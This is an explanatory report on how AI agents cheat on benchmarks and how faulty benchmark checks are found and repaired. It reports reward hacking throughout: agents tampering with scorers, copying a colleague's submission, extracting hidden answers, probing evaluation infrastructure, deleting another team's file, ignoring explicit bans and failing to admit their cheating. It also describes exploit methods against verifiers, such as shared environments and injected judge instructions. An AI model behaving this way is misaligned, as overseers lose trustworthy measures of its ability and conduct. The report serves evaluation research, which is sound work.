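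In several environments, honest work cannot succeed. The photograph checker compares answers with random coordinates instead of the place where the picture was taken. The jigsaws have about a thousand pieces, but their checker accepts only a planted eight-digit number. A drawing competition ranks every valid entry sixth. These tasks still look possible to an honest agent, even as its attempts keep failing. An agent's cheating rate here therefore shows how it behaves under repeated failure, and is only weak evidence of how often it cheats on tasks it can do honestly.

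In one trajectory, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission. It wrote that it should not look at or copy the file, then opened it in its next action.

Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Each overall rate is an unweighted average across ten categories, which hides large differences between them. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 100% of knowledge-work episodes and 2% of board-game episodes. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories but did in 62% of mathematical research episodes. Many of these category rates are based on only 20 to 40 episodes.

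In September, Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported quite different rates, ranging from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gave 11% for Opus 5.5, which agrees with Phan and colleagues. The minimum was lower in October mainly because the September comparison did not include Opus 5.5. Astra's rate barely changed, from 48.2% to 47.4%.

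New models do not explain the whole difference, though. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Muse Spark 1.3 among the models in the September results, running in Meta's own harness. If the lowest rate in those results was 48.2%, Muse Spark's must have been at least that high, yet the later figure for the same model and harness is 39%. The tasks, the scoring or the set of runs must have changed as well.

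### Why the rates cannot be ranked together

In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker with its own test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary all count as reward hacking. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

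The number of runs behind these percentages is unclear. Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, but 62.8% of 125 is not a whole number. Two variants of each scenario would make 250 runs, and the rates would then correspond to 2 and 157 runs, but this is a guess.

The drop in Astra's shortcut rate from 47% in version 6 to 0.8% in version 6.2 does not show that the model improved, because the two tests differ too much. A small change in instructions can produce a drop almost as large. Phan and colleagues cut the rate of the unchanged GPT-6 Astra from 47.4% to 2.8% by adding "Don't cheat!" to their prompts.

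How often a model cheats also depends on the harness. Excluding sycophancy, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases in Meta's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. The same switch lowered GPT-6 Astra's average slightly, from 51.7% to 49.2%. A ranking of models by cheating rate can therefore depend on the choice of harness.

Two audits of the same benchmark can report cheating rates that differ tenfold. Cybench tests agents on cybersecurity challenges in which they must find a hidden string called a flag. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 3.4% of successful Cybench runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports 37.1% for 22 models on 23 tasks. According to that paper, its audit covered more models and flagged web searches by their apparent intent, for instance when the query named the challenge. The earlier audit looked for confirmed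 use of a published solution or overwritten tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used cybersecurity tasks, and defined cheating as breaking a stated rule or going beyond what the task allows. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each and that all five cheated. Their rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

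| Test | What counts | What the rate is a share of | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchShield | Exploit attempts, including failed ones | Selected trajectories | 69% |
| CheatBench | Mostly attempts to use a planted shortcut | Episodes, averaged over categories | 11.2–77.9% |
| Gray Swan | Tampering, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | Tests | 0.8% and 62.8% for two of the models |
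| AISI | Attempts that break rules or exceed the task's scope | All runs of each model | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | Successful runs | 37.1% |

The last row shows why the denominator matters. In Kouremetis's data, agents passed 41.5% of runs on average and solved 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs but 37.1% of successful ones.

Comparing agents within one test is safer, provided that the prompts, harnesses and scoring stay the same. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three newer agents on matched examples from four tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and cheated less often when they did find one. An agent's cheating rate can therefore be low partly because it did not notice the opportunity.

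### Is it cheating if nobody forbade it?

A natural objection to CheatBench is that an agent does nothing wrong by reading a file in its workspace if nobody has told it not to. People usually want an agent to look around and use what it finds. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug may be delighted if it finds a working fix in another branch.

Phan and colleagues agree that consulting existing work is often fine, but argue that the assignment sets expectations without listing every forbidden act. For example, an interviewer assessing someone's writing need not say that copying another candidate's story is off limits. They also argue that an explicit ban would change what the test measures, because the agent would then only have to follow an instruction, and the ban would be a hint that somebody was checking for that behaviour.

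This reply works better for some environments than for others. In the writing task, the agent's instructions are to "match or beat" another candidate's submission, and it has a checker that accepts only matching or nearly identical text. This arguably leaves it unclear whether the agent is supposed to see that submission. Phan and colleagues found that wording has a large effect when they reran another researcher's chess test. The original instructions were to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do by its own play. When they instead asked the agent to show its ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's use of a chess engine accessible from its workspace fell from 90% to 15% of games, and Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from 20 games.

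The rates alone don't show why "Don't cheat!" affected Astra. It may have taken silence as permission, which would support the objection, or it may have recognised the expectation and respected it only when reminded. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose rate was still 58.9% with that reminder. When the reminder was instead to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, Gemini's rate rose from 74.9% to 79.6%.

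Some models also cheated on Cybench when explicitly told not to. Kouremetis reports that the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

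Blame matters less to someone who wants to know what an agent can do. If an agent reads the coordinates of a photograph from a file, its score doesn't measure its skill at recognising places, even if the agent was allowed to open the file. The evaluator still has to decide what to do with the run.

### Three ways to score the same runs

METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its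 intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR normally counts a cheated run as a failure. It also calculated the horizon with cheated runs left out, and with cheated runs counted as successes. Each rule makes an assumption about what would have happened if the model had worked honestly. For a given task, let h be the number of honest successes, f the number of honest failures and x the number of cheated runs. If a share c of the cheated runs would have succeeded without cheating, the honest success rate is

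(h + cx)/(h + f + x).

Nobody observes c, so each scoring rule has to assume a value for it. The table shows the results of applying the three rules to an invented task with two honest successes, two honest failures and six cheated runs, alongside METR's actual estimates.

| Treatment of cheated runs | Assumed value of c | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
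| Count as failures | 0 | 20% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Discard | h/(h + f), the honest runs' success rate | 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 1 | 80% | Over 270 hours |

If the invented task took a person ten hours, the first rule would suggest a horizon below ten hours, the second about ten, and the third more than ten. In METR's test, the third rule raised the estimate far above the length of the longest tasks, into a range where METR does not consider its test reliable.

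Counting cheated runs as failures helps avoid overstating an agent's ability, but it underrates an agent that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. That error also matters when evaluating dangerous capabilities. This scoring method makes most sense for measuring how often an agent completes tasks within the rules.

Discarding the runs assumes that, without shortcuts, the agent would have done as well in them as in the others. This is doubtful if agents turn to exploits when honest work is going badly, as Opus 5 did after seven rejections. The remaining runs would then overstate the agent's ability. Discarding also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

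Using a score that counts cheated runs as successes to estimate honest ability assumes that the model could have done every one of those tasks properly. The score can instead be used to measure whether the model can get the result by any available means, but it then carries over to real work only if similar shortcuts exist there. A company that asks for new software seldom has a hidden copy of the finished code for the agent to extract.

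METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

The choice of rule matters less where cheating is rarer or the measure needs no extrapolation. In Kouremetis's Cybench results, the average pass rate is 26.1% if cheated passes count as failures and 41.5% if they count as successes. Excluding those runs would give about 31%. Cheating inflated some models' pass rates much more, by up to fivefold.

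Evaluators can also close the shortcut and rerun the tasks to measure c instead of guessing it. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Such a block may also cut off legitimate help, so some of the drop may be unrelated to cheating.

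Every scoring rule depends on detecting cheating, because an undetected cheated run counts as a success under any rule. Asking the model whether it cheated is not reliable. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's tests, models identified their own cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. If METR missed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, even the 11.3-hour estimate could be too high.

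## How are faulty benchmark checks found and repaired?

Detecting a cheated run lets researchers correct one score, but the weakness that allowed it stays in the benchmark. To find such weaknesses, they attack the benchmark as a dishonest agent might, which reveals how failed work can pass, or ask experts to check its tasks and tests one by one. Expert reviews have also found many tests that reject correct work, which an attacker has no reason to look for.

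### Attacking a benchmark before an agent does

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley described an agent they had built to exploit the scoring of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent solved none of the tasks but scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software.

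The team's scanner, BenchJack, automates this kind of attack (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*). A coding agent reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the evaluation set-up handles something the tested agent can influence. It then searches for known kinds of flaw, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and keeps improving it to pass as many tasks as possible. The last step matters because a score is easy to verify, unlike a language model's claim to have found a flaw. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to an agent in a normal run.

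Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks, a different selection from April's. It listed 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark, with near-perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes different kinds of tasks, the exploit passed all the database tasks. The number of flaws is a poor guide to the damage because most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can matter more than dozens of isolated ones.

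The exploit rates are best read as minimums, because OSWorld's rate rose from 73% in the April audit to at least 90% in the May audit.

### Weaknesses and their repairs

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes, which fall into three broad groups.

| Weakness | Spreadsheet example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within reach | A workbook with the correct totals sits in a folder the agent can open, or on a public website | Keep reference answers out of the agent's environment and restrict its network access |
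| Agent and verifier share an environment | The agent can alter the program that compares the totals, or the file in which that program records its verdict | Grade in a separate, clean environment, and treat whatever the agent leaves behind as data, never as code to run |
| Loose matching and gaps in the scoring | The check accepts any cell that contains the word "total", or a judging model obeys an instruction that the agent typed into a cell | Compare exact values, separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions, and try wrong and empty workbooks before release |

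In SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, the agent and the tests share an environment, so the agent's files can affect the results. The evaluation set-up restores the official test files before running them, but it leaves other files that the agent has added. One of those files can change what the test program reports, and the set-up accepts the altered report. Sharing an environment was also the main flaw in SkillsBench, which researchers use to measure the value of agent skills. The exploit on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, combined leaked answers with loose text matching.

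To test repairs, Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark. After the patch, the original exploit failed on almost every task of almost every benchmark. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions again from scratch, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed subset of SWE-bench, remained highly exploitable. Rerunning only the old exploits would have made nearly all the repairs look successful.

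Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design. For example, when the agent and the verifier run in the same process, a patch can block one route of attack but cannot isolate the verifier from the agent. The four benchmarks that responded well were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the exploitable share was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The distinction between a bug and a design flaw is not clear-cut, though, because the same audit lists poor isolation as a main flaw of SWE-bench Pro.

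A rate of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. A repair can also make a verifier too strict, which an attack would not reveal. To catch this, developers also need to run correct solutions through the repaired verifier, as Gaia2's developers did with theirs.

Wang and colleagues also offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions to use before release. Hao Wang, who led the work, told Buntz that many agent benchmarks skip the design stage that older software development methods made explicit.

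### What the exploits mean for published scores

When an exploit can pass nearly every task in a benchmark, a high score is weak evidence of skill unless someone has inspected the runs. The exploit does not show how any particular model earned its score. BenchJack studies a benchmark's code solely to beat it, whereas an ordinary agent would have to come across the weakness while working on a task.

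When SWE-bench Pro launched, the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored only 23.3% and 23.1%, according to its developer, Scale Labs. BenchJack's exploit later passed nearly all of the benchmark's tasks, so a model that routinely used anything similar would have scored far higher.

However, shortcuts have inflated some published scores. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, which had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version history. Counting those answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%. Discovering the copying required examining what the model did during its runs, which is also the purpose of BenchShield's recording system.

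### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

An exploit produces false passes. The opposite error is a false fail, in which the verifier rejects correct work. Let t be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, a the share of correct work that the verifier rejects, and b the share of incorrect work that it accepts. Then

measured score = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b.

The table applies this to verifiers that make one or both errors a quarter of the time.

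| True success rate | Rejects a quarter of correct work | Accepts a quarter of incorrect work | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 40% | 35% |
| 60% | 45% | 70% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 85% | 65% |

The verifier that makes both errors gives the middle agent 55%, close to the agent's true rate of 60%, although a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. It overrates the weakest agent and underrates the strongest. It multiplies any difference between true rates by 1 − a − b, which is one half here, so an agent that improved from 20% to 80% would seem to have gained 30 points instead of 60.

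An agent also learns different things from the two errors. Suppose a spreadsheet check looks for the totals on a sheet named "Summary", but the request never mentions that name. Training would make the agent less likely to produce correct workbooks with other sheet names. A skill library might lose a sound checklist, or gain the line "always name the sheet Summary", which is useless in most offices. If the agent never tries the name, all its attempts fail and it learns nothing from the task.

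If the check instead reads only half the departments, the agent can learn to skip the rest. The formula treats b as fixed, so it doesn't account for false passes increasing during training.

### How SWE-bench's criteria changed

SWE-bench, first released in 2023, has been repaired several times, mostly to reduce false fails. In each task, the agent has to fix a problem that users or developers reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Its change must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

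The projects' own programmers had written these tests to check one particular fix. Some tests rejected other correct fixes, some failed because of the computer's set-up, and some problem descriptions were too vague. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. False fails mattered to OpenAI partly for safety reasons. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of one of the company's risk levels, so a benchmark that underrated models could hide a risk.

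OpenAI examined the subset again after progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

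- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so fixes that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

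OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, so at least that share of the full set is flawed. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark evaluations, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Auditing tasks that a model fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it will miss a test so weak that o3 always passed it. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions, whereas OpenAI reported that the tests reject correct ones.

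Unfair tests also increased the advantage that models gained from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter in a later release. A programmer who knew only the description would probably have failed. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

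METR (2026) looked for the opposite error, in which tests pass inadequate code. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. This figure is adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the original human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them.

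The true rate of false passes is probably lower than half. The maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but rejected others only for poor style. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get.

METR's maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected one in only 1 of 27 tasks. This is far lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. A task can have an unfair test even if every patch submitted for it is wrong. OpenAI also chose the tasks most likely to have unfair tests, while METR's sample was small and came from three projects.

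### The replacement had similar flaws

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI describes how it did the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

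An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Neither review covered the tasks the filter did not flag, so the estimate leaves out any flaws in them.

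Many of the flaws were familiar, such as tests that demanded unstated details and descriptions that left out requirements. Some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The two reviews differed most about these weak tests. The engineers considered them the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. An AI investigator may find it harder to notice a missing test than an unfair one.

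A model can pass a broken task. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but if 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. It may have submitted incomplete fixes that weak tests accepted, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution, but the score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

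VentureBeat reports that another audit, by the company Datacurve, found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro trials it reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it has an interest in the result. Its figure is similar to OpenAI's, but this may be a coincidence because Datacurve counted verdicts and OpenAI counted tasks.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because the descriptions and tests in software projects were meant for people who could discuss a change with one another.

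### Scores before and after a repair

Once a benchmark has changed, a new score may not be comparable with an old one. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts, is an example. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the dataset, and Epoch AI released a second version on June 12. According to the change record in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the second version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

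Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version, while their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set. Comparing these results with another model's score on the old version would overstate Fable 5's advantage, because the repair itself raised scores.

Repairing a benchmark can raise a model's score a lot, even if the model is no better at mathematics. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 12, removed 7 and left 31 unchanged. Suppose a model solves 20 of the unchanged problems, and the old version marks all its answers to the faulty ones as wrong. It scores 20 out of 50, or 40%. If it also solves 8 of the 12 corrected problems, it scores 28 out of 43 on the new version, or 65%.

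To compare models fairly, the evaluator can either rerun the older models on the new version or compare all models only on the problems that did not change. In the example, the model gets 20 out of 31 on those problems under either version. Rerunning the models is better if the harness has also changed, because a new harness can affect performance on every problem.

A benchmark's evaluation set-up can change even if its tasks stay the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and performance improved significantly. It called the result version 2.0.0, reran key models and removed earlier results from its default chart. It said it did not expect three later updates, up to version 2.0.3, to affect existing scores. Epoch AI also says it blocks network access and deletes any version history later than the reported problem, so that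 agents cannot look up the human fix.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 to evaluate GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Epoch AI found a difference of about 0.1 points for GPT-5 Mini.

A benchmark's version record should give the date and version number, list the tasks added, corrected or removed, and describe changes to the tests, environment, harness and compute limits. It should also give the expected effect on scores and list the models the evaluator has rerun. The old version should remain available, as FrontierMath's does, so that other researchers can measure how much of a rise in scores came from the repair.

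## How can a benchmark measure what a skill adds?

Even when a benchmark's checks are sound, an agent's score with skills does not show how much the skills contributed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on the same tasks with and without skills. With skills, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.1% of the tasks and Kimi K2.6 passed 54.0%. Without them, the pass rates were 45.7% and 33.4%, so the skills added 8.4 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 20.6 for Kimi K2.6.

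This difference is called the paired gain. The evaluator runs the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with and without the skill, and keeps the verifier and the compute limits fixed. If dᵢ is the success rate on task i with the skill minus the success rate without it, then over N tasks

paired gain = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/N.

Comparing average pass rates with and without skills can mislead if the averages cover different agent configurations. In the first edition of SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills passed 21.0% of tasks on average, and agents without skills passed 24.3%, an apparent loss of 3.3 points. But the no-skills average includes two Gemini configurations that could not run the self-written condition. The five configurations that ran both conditions averaged 22.3% without skills, so their actual loss was 1.3 points.

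The harness has to match too. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points from skills in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness, although the tasks and skills were the same.

Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain, which is the paired gain divided by the room for improvement (1 minus the success rate without the skill). Going from 90% to 95% gives the same normalised gain as going from 10% to 55%, since each closes half the gap to a perfect score. The second change is far more useful to someone whose agent usually fails, so reports of the normalised gain should include both success rates.

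### What carefully chosen skills added

Each SkillsBench task comes with a folder of skills, a reference solution and fixed tests. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find and apply them on its own. The skills must suit a class of tasks, and an automated audit checks them for file names, constants or expected outputs that would give away the answer to a specific task.

| | First edition (February 2026) | Latest edition |
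|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 86, of which 84 were evaluated | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Trajectories | 7,308 | 9,396 |
| Average pass rate without and with curated skills | 24% and 41% | 34% and 51% |
| Average paired gain | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Range across combinations | 13.6 to 23.3 points | 4.1 to 25.7 points |

The averages barely differ, but the models, harnesses and some of the tasks changed between editions, so this is not a replication.

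Skills helped most when a task depended on a procedure the models did not know or did not think to use. One task asked which river stations are at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and the functions needed to fit it, which raised the pass rate to 68.5%.

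In the first edition, 16 of the 84 tasks had a lower pass rate with skills, and the largest drop was 39.3 points. For the latest edition, Li and colleagues compared trajectories on nine tasks where agents did worse with skills and found three recurring patterns. Some skills led agents to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, some replaced a better approach that the model would have taken by itself, and others required software that the agent could not debug.

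These nine losses are small, between 1.9 and 7.4 points. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 combinations with three runs each), so a loss of 1.9 points is a single run. Even if a skill had no effect, some tasks would look worse by chance, so a count of tasks that got worse should be reported with the size of each loss.

A paired gain can also have causes other than the procedure in the skill. Skills give the model more text to work with, which might itself help, and SkillsBench has no control condition with irrelevant text or plain reference documentation of the same length as the skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend such controls for future work.

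Verifier errors are another possible cause. Errors that occur at the same rates with and without the skill only shrink the measured gain, but a skill can change those rates. Suppose an agent correctly completes 40% of its spreadsheet tasks with or without a skill. Without it, the verifier accepts all of the correct workbooks and 10% of the incorrect ones, so the measured score is 46%. The skill tells the agent to fill every empty total with a zero, and the verifier now accepts 50% of the incorrect workbooks. The score rises to 70%, a paired gain of 24 points, although the agent completes no more tasks correctly than before.

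This is a practical concern for SkillsBench, whose tests BenchJack exploited. Li and colleagues studied the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that effective skills often stated the exact file format the verifier inspected or the mathematical property it tested. Such details can be legitimate expertise, because real users also need the right format. But testing whether the skill improved the underlying work would require a second verifier that checks the work in a different way.

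### Skills that agents write for themselves

The first edition of SkillsBench also asked agents to write down useful procedures before starting a task. Scores fell slightly on average, although Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points while GPT-5.2 lost 5.6. Some agents wrote advice too vague to use, such as naming a data-processing library without saying which functions to call. Others did not recognise that the task needed specialised knowledge.

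In the latest edition, one session writes the skills and a fresh session tries to solve the task with them. Li and colleagues tested three combinations of model and harness this way, and they scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than they did without skills. Curated skills raised the same combinations' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

The trajectories suggest that badly written skills are only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues inspected twelve trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in ten of them the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task. On one file-conversion task, the agent produced a correct file during the writing session but saved it only in a temporary folder, because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The run ended before the solving session produced anything.

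When agents did use their own skills, they could repeat errors that the skills stated as fact. In a task that required calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent wrote a skill stating that the measurements were in millimetres, and the solving session then submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. This case is not clear-cut, because the maintainers changed the verifier ten days later to also accept the millimetre interpretation.

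The clearest success was no better as evidence of learning. On a task about web pages whose layout jumps around, the agent passed every time with the self-written skill and never with the curated one. The self-written skill came from a session in the same environment as the task, and it listed the exact components to repair and every identifier the verifier checked. It was an answer key for that one task and would be of little use on another website.

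The skill was also not the only difference between the paired runs. The Claude Code runs with self-written skills used a higher reasoning-effort setting than the runs without skills. More effort should normally help, so this probably does not explain the loss.

These experiments test skills written before the agent has attempted the task. Agents that learn from experience can draw on earlier runs and their verdicts, so the results are a poor guide to whether an agent can learn useful skills through practice.

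### Why public skills may add much less

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) examines what happens when a programmer installs a publicly available skill. It pairs each of 98 public software engineering skills with a real software project, fixed at one version. The agent has to meet a stated requirement in that project, with and without the skill.

Few of the skills helped. The best added 17.7 points by supplying steps the agent would otherwise have left out, while the worst reduced performance by 17.0 points because the agent followed the skill's template even where it contradicted the task's explicit instructions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) also describes the benchmark's gains as limited and links its regressions to conflicts with the surrounding project. A spreadsheet skill could cause a similar failure if it told the agent to always create a new summary sheet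 when the user had asked for the totals on an existing one.

The subject matter explains part of the contrast with SkillsBench. In the first edition of SkillsBench, skills added 4.5 points on software engineering tasks, the smallest gain of any field, and 51.9 points on healthcare tasks. Models see a lot of programming in training, so a general guide to writing software often gives them little new information. Their training data contains far fewer instructions for reconciling laboratory records from different hospitals.

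SkillsBench also selects for skills that work. Li and colleagues scored public skills on a 12-point quality scale and found an average of 6.2, while the skills in their benchmark average 10.1. They reject tasks that an agent can solve without procedural guidance, and reviewers run each proposed task with and without its skills before accepting it. This is a sensible way to find tasks on which skills matter, but it raises the average gain because tasks where the skill makes no difference are less likely to be included. Li and colleagues describe the result as an optimistic scenario.

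The two benchmarks are therefore compatible. A developer who has written a good procedure for a specialised task might expect a gain like those in SkillsBench. Someone who downloads a general programming skill should expect much less, and should test it in their own project first.

### The same skills, evaluated twice

A single paired comparison is still noisy, because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing a task and a skill makes no difference. With one run with the skill and one without, the skill has a 25% chance of seeming to help and a 25% chance of seeming to do harm.

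*VISE* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) evaluated skills from several revision methods twice on SkillsBench tasks. One method, CoEvoSkills, improves skills together with the checks on them. Its average score on 85 tasks fell from 52.44 out of 100 in the first evaluation to 46.44 in the second, but its gain over the paired runs without skills hardly changed, from 10.24 points to 9.96. The baseline needs rerunning each time because the scores with skills alone might have suggested that the skills had become less useful.

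These gains imply that the baseline also fell, from about 42.2 to 36.5. A drop in both conditions suggests a shared cause, such as a slower server or a change in the model service. Subtracting one score from the other removes a shared effect but not the random variation between individual runs, because the runs with and without the skill are separate attempts.

The exact gains are uncertain because a table in the same paper gives baseline scores of 45.74 and 37.66 for these two evaluations, which would make the gains 6.70 and 8.78. The baseline fell whichever scores are correct, but the two gains would be less similar if the table is correct.

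The average also does not show changes in which tasks benefited. Liu and colleagues classify each task by whether its score was higher, lower or unchanged with the skill.

| CoEvoSkills, 85 tasks | First evaluation | Second evaluation | Same result both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better with the skill | 17 | 18 | 10 |
| No difference | 59 | 57 | 47 |
| Worse with the skill | 9 | 10 | 6 |

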